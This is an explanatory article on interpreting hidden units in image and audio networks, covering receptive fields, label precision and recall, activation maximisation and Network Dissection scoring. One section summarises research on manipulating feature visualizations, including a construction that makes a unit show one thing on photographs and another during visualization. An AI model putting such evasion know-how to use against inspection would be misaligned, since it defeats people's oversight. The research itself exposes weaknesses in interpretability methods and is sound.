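# What Individual Hidden Units in Image and Audio Networks Respond To

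## What is a hidden unit, and what does it mean to say that it responds to something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into an output, such as the name of an object or a musical genre, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a hidden unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one of the variables they compute. Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until the outputs are right often enough, and those weights determine how each unit behaves. Yet researchers often find that the inputs that give a particular unit high values have something in common, such as chequered textures, bass drums or coughing.

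Researchers disagree about how much such findings are worth. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours spent studying single units in image networks and concluded that the typical unit is understandable, though some make sense only in combination. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) concluded that there are none in the hidden layers of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common design for images. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about what it means to say that a unit "responds to" something, which the arithmetic helps clarify.

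### From pixels to an activation map

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across it. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products, a procedure that Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, set out in all its variants. Take an image four pixels wide and three high, dark (0) on the left and light (1) on the right, and a filter of two by two:

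```
image        filter      activation map
0 0 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1      -1  1       0 2 0
0 0 1 1
```

At the top left, the filter covers four dark pixels, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it straddles the boundary, and the sum is (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. After another step, it covers four light pixels, so the negative and positive weights cancel and the sum is 0 again. The lower row gives the same three numbers. Each of the six results is an activation, and together they form the activation map. This filter responds to a vertical boundary with the dark side on the left, which means only that such a boundary produces a high number. A boundary with the dark side on the right would give −2, which many networks replace with 0 using a rule called ReLU.

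A convolutional layer has many filters, each of which produces a map called a channel. In such a layer, "unit" means a whole channel, because a single set of weights produces every number in the map. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that Gale and colleagues examined most closely, has 96 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in its fifth. The fully connected layers that follow include two hidden layers of 4,096 units each. A unit in these layers takes input from the entire layer below and has one activation per photograph instead of a map.

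Each activation in the example depends on four pixels. Now add a second layer, with another two-by-two filter that slides over the first layer's map. Each of its activations depends on four numbers in that map, and those four together depend on a patch of nine pixels. The patch is the activation's receptive field, a name that, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, comes from neurophysiology. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers:

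$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at a time. Two layers with filters of width 2 and stride 1 give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the example. The receptive field of a unit in the last map of AlexNet is 195 pixels wide. In the last map of ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, it is 483 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel photographs these networks usually take.

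These widths overstate how much of the input strongly affects a unit. In the two-layer example, the central pixel of the nine reaches the upper activation by four routes and a corner pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in deep stacks the influence of pixels often falls away from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The influential region widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field widens in direct proportion to the number of layers. A unit whose receptive field covers a whole street scene may therefore depend mostly on a small part of it, so naming the unit after the street can easily be a mistake.

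Many newer image and audio networks are transformers, which typically cut their input into patches and keep a list of numbers for each. Their layers alternate between attention, which mixes information across patches, and feed-forward layers, which apply the same weights to every patch separately. Researchers usually inspect units in the feed-forward layers. Each of these units has one activation per patch, so its activations still form a coarse map, but because of attention, each activation can depend on the entire input from the first layer on.

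### How sound enters a network

Some audio networks take the raw waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings, and a filter slides along its single axis, time. Many others take a spectrogram. *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) describes making one by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames, splitting each frame into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, and keeping only the strength of each frequency. This discards the phase, which records how the component waves line up. Side by side, the frames form a picture with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and loudness shown as brightness.

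A spectrogram can go into the same kind of network as a photograph, but its axes are time and frequency. *Pruning vs XNOR-Net* (2021), a study of sound classification on small devices, points out that both axes of an image are space, and a face that moves in any direction is still the same face. A shape that moves up a spectrogram, however, changes in pitch. A vertical line is energy at many frequencies at one moment, which is a sudden onset such as a clap, and a horizontal line is a held tone. The same weights that let the small filter from the example mark the edge of a wall in a photograph let it mark the start of a sound in a spectrogram, because it gives a high number where two neighbouring frequency bands go from quiet to loud together.

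Texture also means something different in sound. Two distant patches of the same texture in a photograph may both be grass, but similar patterns at 0–50 Hz and at 16–18 kHz probably have little to do with each other, according to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026). A sound texture is therefore better understood as a sustained pattern of harmony, rhythm or noise, rather than a single event.

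Some designers make the network treat time and frequency differently. Sander Dieleman's *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning* describes a network that takes spectrograms of 599 frames by 128 frequency bands and slides its filters along time only. Each first-layer filter covers four frames and all the frequencies, so its activation map is a single row with one number per moment. Because the filter doesn't slide along frequency, it can respond to one particular pitch, whereas a small filter that slides in both directions gives the same activation for the same pattern at high or low frequencies.

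### Matching a unit to a concept

In this research, a concept is a property that people can name and label, such as a texture, an object, an instrument or a pitch. A match is a claim that a given unit responds to a given concept. To find one, researchers run a collection of images or recordings, called the probe dataset, through the trained network and compare the unit's activations with the presence of the concept. The practice is modelled on neuroscience experiments that record from a single cell while an animal looks at pictures, to find which ones excite it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which automated the matching for image networks, makes this comparison. Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers can record every unit on every image.

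Two numbers describe how good a match is. Choose a threshold and call the unit active on any input above it. Precision is the share of active inputs that contain the concept. Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy case with six photographs, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three. Four candidate labels then fare as follows:

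| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

Making a label too narrow lowers precision, and making it too broad lowers recall. Looking only at the three active photographs is not enough to choose between "pet" and "animal", because both labels fit all three.

Papers use these two terms differently. Gale and colleagues use them in the sense just given. Oikarinen and colleagues swap them, and so do Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, because both groups treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Figures from papers that do this need to be swapped back before they are compared with figures from papers that don't.

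### Three claims in one phrase

"This unit detects X" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- The peak claim: the inputs that give the unit its highest activations contain X.
- The detector claim: high activation reliably indicates X, and X reliably produces high activation. In the terms above, precision and recall are both high.
- The use claim: the network uses the unit's output to handle X.

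Suppose a network that names everyday sounds is tested on 10,000 clips, 100 of which contain coughing, and the 20 clips that activate one of its units most strongly are all coughs. The peak claim is true. But suppose the unit responds to any abrupt onset across many frequencies, which appears as a vertical line in the spectrogram, and these 20 coughs, recorded close to the microphone, happen to be the most abrupt sounds in the dataset. At a moderate threshold the unit is active on 500 clips, of which 40 contain coughs and 460 are claps, slammed doors and dropped plates. Its precision is 8 per cent, and its recall is 40 per cent because the muffled coughs do not reach the threshold, so the detector claim is false. When the unit's output is set to zero, the network names coughs as well as before but starts to confuse slammed doors with thunder, so the use claim is also false.

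The label was wrong because two properties occurred together in the loudest examples. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, make the same point with apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a brain response to redness looks like a response to ripeness. Testing ripe green apples can separate the two. For the invented unit, muffled coughs and sharp claps would serve the same purpose.

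Gale and colleagues describe a real unit much like this one, in AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. Their images included 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 give a recall of about 5 per cent, and 72 of the monarchs gave an activation of exactly zero. They regard the cut-off for calling a unit a "detector" as a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit is active on most members of the category and on more members than non-members.

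There is a case for giving more weight to inputs that activate a unit strongly. In *Curve detectors*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 whose high activations reliably come from curves. Its activation is usually zero or close to it, and most of the images they hand-labelled as curves also fall in that low range, they think partly because of labelling error. They argue that a, barely active unit has little effect on later layers, so each activation should count in proportion to its size. Curves and imperfect curves then account for 55 per cent of the weighted total. This is a fair answer to the objection that every faint activation is a false alarm. It gives less support to a label meant to cover all curves, because recall also depends on the curves that barely activate the unit.

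Such counting cannot establish the use claim, because a unit may carry information about a concept that no later layer uses. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish what a network encodes from what it uses. Pohl and colleagues hold that direct intervention gives the strongest evidence of use. In one of their examples, electrically stimulating cells tuned to one direction of motion pushed monkeys' reports towards that direction. In an artificial network, a researcher can replace the unit's value with zero (ablation) or with its value on another input, and see whether the output changes as expected from the label. The use claim can also be true when the detector claim is false. Fifty units that each respond loosely to abrupt sounds might together let a network recognise coughs, even though none of them is a cough detector.

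Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single label fits them. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether it was responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share, and found that it responds to whiskers and fur in cats and to shiny bodywork in cars. The invented cough unit is not polysemantic, because coughs and claps share an abrupt onset, and "abrupt onset" would be a better label for it. No single word would work for the cat-and-car unit. Its top-activating photographs may not reveal this, because if cats give somewhat higher activations than cars, the first twenty will all show cats.

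## How do researchers find the images that excite a unit?

The simplest way to inspect a unit is to look at its weights, which requires no photographs. In the first layer, each weight multiplies a pixel, so a filter's weights form a small picture of the pattern it responds to, such as the boundary between dark and light in the earlier example. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, inspected AlexNet's first layer and found filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. They then built a similar network with filters 7 pixels wide instead of 11 and a stride of 2 instead of 4, and it classified photographs more accurately.

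Researchers can't tell what excites a unit in a deeper layer by viewing its weights as an image. A weight in the third layer multiplies the activation of a unit in the second, so a grid of such weights does not look like anything in a photograph.

### From top examples to the part that matters

For deeper units, researchers run a probe dataset through the network and look at the images that activate the unit most, called its top-activating examples. For a convolutional unit, they rank the images by the maximum or average value of its activation map.

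The list doesn't show what in the photographs excites the unit. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit with a high activation for a lawn mower on grass. The unit may respond to the mower, the grass or both.

Zeiler and Fergus approached this problem by running the network backwards, a method known as deconvolution. It relies on max-pooling, a step after some layers in networks like AlexNet that keeps only the highest number in each small region of a map.

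1. Run a photograph through the network and record, at each max-pooling step, where the highest number in each region was.
2. In the layer under study, set every activation to zero except the one of interest.
3. Go down one layer. Put each number back at its recorded position, replace negative numbers with zero, and apply the layer's own filters flipped horizontally and vertically, which spreads each number over the positions it came from.
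4. Repeat until the pixels.

The resulting projection looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus made projections for the nine highest activations of each unit they displayed. The top nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass in the background of each. Other projections showed corners in the second layer, mesh patterns in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. Researchers later converted similar projections from music networks into sound.

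A projection depends on the photograph as well as the unit, because the recorded positions come from that photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) makes this point and adds that the method does not always work well in networks without max-pooling. Researchers can instead compute the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the activation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the two methods are closely connected.

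Occlusion is a cruder method but easier to trust. The researcher covers part of the image, runs it through the network again and measures how much the unit's activation falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a dog, and one fifth-layer unit's activation dropped when the square covered the dog's face, the same region that deconvolution had picked out. They also tracked how the square affected the network's classification. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit responded to the writing on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

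Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure how much of an image affects a unit. They took each unit's top-activating images and made about 5,000 copies of each, placing a random 11-by-11-pixel patch at a different position in every copy. They mapped where the patch lowered the unit's activation, centred each map on the position of the highest activation, and averaged the maps. For units in the last feature maps of an AlexNet-style network, the region that affected activation was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the full receptive field is 195 pixels wide. In the first layer, the two widths were almost the same, at 18 and 19 pixels.

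### Naming the units of a scene network

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to name what the units responded to. They compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One had learned to sort 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for the objects in the photographs.

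The probe dataset had about 200,000 images, half centred on objects and half on scenes. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the 60 images with the highest activations, each cropped to the region that activated the unit. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which the workers had to mark as misfits.

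A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues compared only units with a precision above 75 per cent, which means at least 46 of the 60 images fitted. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer passed. In both networks, the early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, which had more units for parts.

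In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units responded to objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people at different scales or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a particular type. The object network had 15 units for dogs in the same layer and several more for dogs' legs and bodies, which reflects the many animals in ImageNet.

The number of units that responded to an object correlated strongly (0.84) with how many kinds of scene the object was the best clue to, and only moderately (0.54) with how often it appeared in the photographs. This suggests that units form for objects that help identify scenes, more than for objects that are common. A separate experiment supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the network's score for the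 correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The last versions that it still correctly classified as bedrooms contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases and a window in 21 per cent.

The 75 per cent rule is weaker than it may sound, because it covers only the top 60 of 200,000 images (0.03 per cent), and the person who chose the name also decided which images fitted it. The monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues described would pass easily, even though it misses the great majority of monarch pictures. The rule supports claims about the images that excite a unit most, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of all images of a subject that excite the unit. For the object units, Zhou and colleagues also compared the regions where the units were active with the outlines of labelled objects in another set of photographs, and found that many matched well.

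### Computing an image from scratch

A probe dataset contains only the images that somebody collected. Activation maximisation removes that limit by computing an input that makes the activation as high as possible. If $f(x)$ is the unit's activation for an image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

which means the image for which $f$ is highest. The usual procedure, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes out, starts from random noise and repeats a small change many times:

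$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The fraction is the gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This method keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the pixels, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

If the search starts from four grey pixels of brightness 0.5, the earlier two-by-two filter, with its weights of −1 and 1, has an activation of 0. The gradient is −1 for the left pixels and 1 for the right ones, so with $\eta$ = 0.1 the left pixels darken to 0.4 and the right ones brighten to 0.6, which raises the activation to 0.4. After five steps the left pixels are black and the right ones are white, forming the boundary that the filter responds to. The activation is then 2, the highest possible for pixels between 0 and 1.

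In a deep network the same procedure usually produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which did much to popularise the method, shows images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still produce very high activations. This seems to happen partly because strided and pooling layers create chequerboard patterns in the gradient. More generally, most possible grids of pixels don't look like anything, and the formula doesn't favour those that resemble photographs.

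Researchers therefore add a prior, a preference for images with some natural structure. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,f(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

$R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers also commonly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *SALVE* (2025) combines both and applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

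Nguyen and colleagues used a much stronger prior, a second network $G$ that had learned to turn a list of numbers $y$ into a realistic image. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the list:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \,[\,f(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\,]$$

The search is then limited to images that the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs, and the image for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, which suggests that the network does use the grass. For hidden units in the scene network, the images often agreed with what Zhou and colleagues had found by occlusion.

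When researchers use a generator to make the picture, some of what it shows may come from the generator rather than the unit. *Feature Visualization* and later critics raise this objection, and results from Nguyen and colleagues give it some support. Image quality fell as the inspected network became less like the one on which they had trained the generator, and faces came out badly. They also picked the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how high an activation it produced. A clearer picture is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what the unit responds to.

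### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Supporters of activation maximisation argue that it separates the features that excite a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. A photograph of a dog may also show a lawn, a collar and the sky, but an image computed to excite the unit should contain only what raises its activation. If so, people who see computed images should predict the unit's behaviour better than people who see photographs.

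Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well photographs and computed images help people predict the activations of units in InceptionV1. Participants saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the high one. As a guide, they had nine reference images with high activations and nine with low ones. These were either photographs or images computed with the method in *Feature Visualization*.

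| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% correct | 91 ± 3% correct |
| Computed images | 82 ± 4% correct | 72 ± 4% correct |

Participants without any reference images did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The computed images clearly helped, but photographs helped more, and people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs were still more helpful when participants saw only a single reference image (73 per cent against about 65). Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on units that earlier work had picked out as especially easy to interpret than on random ones.

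The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. They are more cautious about the size of the effect. They tried only one visualisation method, and every question compared an image that produced very high activation with one that produced very low activation, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance.

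In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether computed images isolate what causes a unit to activate. They asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's activation. Participants were right 68 ± 4 per cent of the time with computed images and 60 ± 3 per cent with no images, and simpler kinds of picture helped about as much as computed ones. Computed images should have had a clear lead on this task if they isolated causes. Units in larger networks do not seem easier to interpret either. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks and found no benefit from a bigger model or training set.

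### What the highest activation leaves open

Top-activating photographs and computed images share a weakness because both come from the extreme end of a unit's range. A pattern that reliably produces 70 per cent of the unit's maximum activation may never appear among them, even if it accounts for most of the times the unit is active.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved this as a theorem in *Don't trust your eyes*. For example, a unit might have a single input, the brightness of one pixel, with its lowest activation (0) for black and its highest (1) for white. One such unit's activation could jump to 0.99 at the first trace of light and then rise slowly to 1, while another's could stay below 0.01 until the pixel is almost white. For a mid-grey pixel, the first gives about 0.99 and the second about 0.01, but a person who knows only the two extremes has to make the same guess for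 both. The safest guess, 0.5, is wrong by about half the range in either case.

Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that, for any neural network unit and any rule for predicting activations from its highest and lowest points, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the activation range on some input. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Extra knowledge, such as that the activation only rises as the inputs rise, does not help. They could guarantee exact predictions only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input. The argument also extends to top-activating photographs, because a few high points do little to determine the rest of a function.

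This worst-case result shows that a misleading unit can exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces one. Their theorem is compatible with the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured, since a rule that fails for some units may work well for many others. But nobody can tell from the pictures alone whether a unit is misleading.

The practical remedy is to look also at images that excite the unit less strongly. *Feature Visualization* defends computed images, but says a big advantage of datasets is that they offer examples from the whole range of activations. It also describes a way to compute several different images for one unit, by adding a reward for differences between them. For one unit in InceptionV1, the ordinary computed image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and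 one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better label. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour much like dog fur.

### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit

Computed images have a further problem, because they lie so far from photographs that a network can treat the two differently. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but yields a picture of a doughnut. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that outputs $E$ = 1 for a photograph and $E$ = 0 for a computed image, including the noise from which the computation starts. With $F$ as the activation of the feather unit, $D$ as that of the doughnut unit and $k$ as a very large number, the new unit's activation is

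$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1 - E))$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$. During activation maximisation the second term is zero and $A = D$, so the search moves towards images of doughnuts. They used the same method to make the search produce a different unit's picture for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Computed images produce much higher activations than photographs do, so in another network, ResNet-50, they added filters that output zero unless activations reach the levels computed images produce. All 512 units in a layer then gave nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

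Inspecting the network's wiring would reveal these additions, but they aren't necessary. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) used further training alone to change what the search arrives at, while leaving the network's behaviour on photographs mostly intact. The manipulation could still be detected because most of the unit's top-activating photographs showed what it had responded to all along. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that this check can fail too, because further training can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

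Most networks have not been tampered with, so it matters more whether something similar happens in them. Geirhos and colleagues took an ordinary InceptionV1 and computed images for ten of its output units, each of which stands for a known category. They compared the activations these images produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. By this measure, through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, a computed image of a category resembled photographs of that category no more than photographs of different categories resemble each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain this, because photographs from other collections, including one of objects outside the network's categories, did not show the same lack of similarity.

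Defenders of computed images never claimed that they were enough by themselves. *Feature Visualization* presents them as one building block among several, and Geirhos and colleagues still recommend them for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. This is reasonable on the evidence so far. For example, a computed image can suggest that a unit responds to fur where the photographs suggest dogs, and new photographs can then test whether it does.

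Newer methods try to bring the pictures closer to photographs without a generator. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO, which splits an image into waves, fixes the strength of each wave at the level typical of photographs, and changes only how the waves line up. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect image patches that strongly activate a unit. They then compute a picture whose activations in earlier layers have the same spread of values as those of the patches, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. This discourages repetition of one motif, a common fault of older pictures. To keep out backgrounds such as grass, they give more weight to activations that contribute to the unit.

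VITAL's pictures are much clearer than MACO's. For the output units of ResNet-50, a separate image classifier named the right category for 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study of hidden units, 58 people also rated VITAL's pictures as more similar than MACO's to the patches that activate those units most. But VITAL uses top-activating patches to guide each picture, so the result is a clearer summary of the inputs that activate a unit most and gives no information about those that activate it less.

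## How is an image unit matched to a labelled texture, part or object?

To label a unit by hand, a person has to look at its top-activating photographs and computed images and decide what they have in common. This is slow for a network like ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer alone, and two people may choose different words for the same unit. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues replaced the person with a program that uses a collection of images in which the location of every concept is already marked. The program scores how well each unit's activation map outlines a concept.

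### A dataset of marked concepts

The collection is called Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. It combines five older datasets and has six categories of concept:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | single pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | an outlined region |
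| Part | 234 | 854 | an outlined region |
| Object | 584 | 491 | an outlined region |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |

A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. For the other categories, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and dropped very general words such as "machine". One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

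### Scoring a unit

The procedure for one unit has five steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in values between neighbouring activations smoothly, and mark the positions above the threshold as active.
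4. Compare the active positions with the positions of every concept.
5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of active positions of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of positions labelled with concept $c$, then

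$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the dataset before the division, so a perfect overlap in one image has little effect on the score.

Suppose the images have a million positions in total. The unit is then active on 5,000 of them. If water covers 20,000 positions and the unit is active on 3,000 of these, the combined area is 5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000 = 22,000, and the IoU is 3,000 / 22,000, or about 0.14. Counted by position, precision is 60 per cent (3,000 of 5,000) and recall is 15 per cent (3,000 of 20,000). The IoU depends on both:

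$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall} - 1}$$

IoU therefore penalises labels that are too narrow as well as labels that are too broad. In the earlier example of a unit active on two dogs and a cat, "pet" has the same precision as "animal" and the same recall as "dog" and "cat". But "pet" has the highest IoU, at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues use this case to argue for scores that penalise both kinds of error.

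### What a cut-off of 0.04 lets through

The fixed activation threshold limits the IoU a concept can reach. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions and a concept covers 10 per cent, the IoU is at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, even when the unit is active only on that concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent of positions can therefore never exceed the 0.04 cutoff. Neither can a very small concept that covers only 200 positions in a million, because the unit is active on 5,000 of them and the IoU is at most 200 / 5,000 = 0.04.

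This arithmetic is simplified, because most Broden images have labels in only some of the categories. Bau and colleagues therefore compute each IoU only over images with at least one label in the concept's category, and a unit may be active on much more or less than 0.5 per cent of the positions in those images. If a unit is active on 2 per cent of the positions in the texture images, its IoU with a texture that covers 10 per cent of those positions can reach 0.20.

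The simple version holds for colours because every pixel has a colour label. The pixels are divided among eleven colours, so on average each colour covers about 9 per cent of them and can score at most about 0.055. A unit that responds only to a common colour may therefore be named after a texture or object that scores higher.

An IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. If a unit's active positions were scattered at random over 0.5 per cent of the dataset, its expected IoU with any concept would be about 0.005 at most. But 0.04 is a weak standard for an individual label, since a unit with precision and recall of 8 per cent each would pass. Bau and colleagues call every unit that passes a "detector", but passing is much less than the detector claim requires. They chose 0.04 mainly to count matches when comparing architectures, training tasks and training data, and report that other cut-offs change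 the counts but not the ranking of networks. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the cut-off, although for combinations of units rather than single ones.

The best units score far higher. Bau and colleagues' project website shows ResNet-152 units with IoUs of 0.293 for trains and 0.216 for dogs. Its best example for houses in VGG-16 has an IoU of only 0.070.

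A unit can also have a low IoU because it outlines an object poorly, even if it detects the object well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a VGG-16 unit whose IoU for aeroplanes is 0.09. Applying a single threshold to the unit's highest activation in each ImageNet photograph separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to aeroplanes and everything else, so precision could still be low in a collection where aeroplanes are rare.

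The method also needs an activation map. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes making one for a vision transformer by placing each patch's activation at the patch's position in the image. Over repeated runs, the labels varied least for the transformer and most for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network.

### Why textures are harder to match

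Broden's textures come from a collection that *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced. The collection contains 5,640 images from the web, each labelled with one or more of 47 adjectives. The texture fills the image, so the collection has no outlines of textured regions, and Broden applies each label to the whole image.

A texture label covers the whole image, so a unit that is active on only part of a striped image is scored against all of it. Suppose one unit is active only at the borders between stripes, which cover a tenth of each striped image. Its precision is 100 per cent, its recall is 10 per cent and its IoU is 0.10. Another unit is active on half of every striped image and on an equal area of other textures. Its precision and recall are both 50 per cent, and its IoU is 0.33. The second unit scores higher, despite being less selective, because it is active on more of each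 striped image.

The texture score also ignores any photograph that has no texture labels. A striped shirt in a street scene has no such label, so a match with "striped" is based on close-ups of stripes.

This may help to explain a disagreement about a unit in the fourth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. People who looked at its top-activating images called it a "windows" unit, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". They had seen photographs of scenes and objects, whereas Broden also contains close-ups of chequered patterns. A façade with rows of windows has much the same pattern as a chessboard, so both labels could fit the strongest activations. Testing the unit on photographs of single windows and of chessboards would help to decide between them. The disagreement was reversed for another unit in the same layer, which people labelled "horizontal lines"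 and the program labelled "crosswalk".

The 2020 version of the method avoids the problem by leaving textures out. Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced Broden's hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation network, which outlines the things in an image and covers 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. They also raised the share of positions counted as active from 0.5 to 1 per cent, which doubles the highest score a large concept can reach.

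### What the layers contain, and whether people agree

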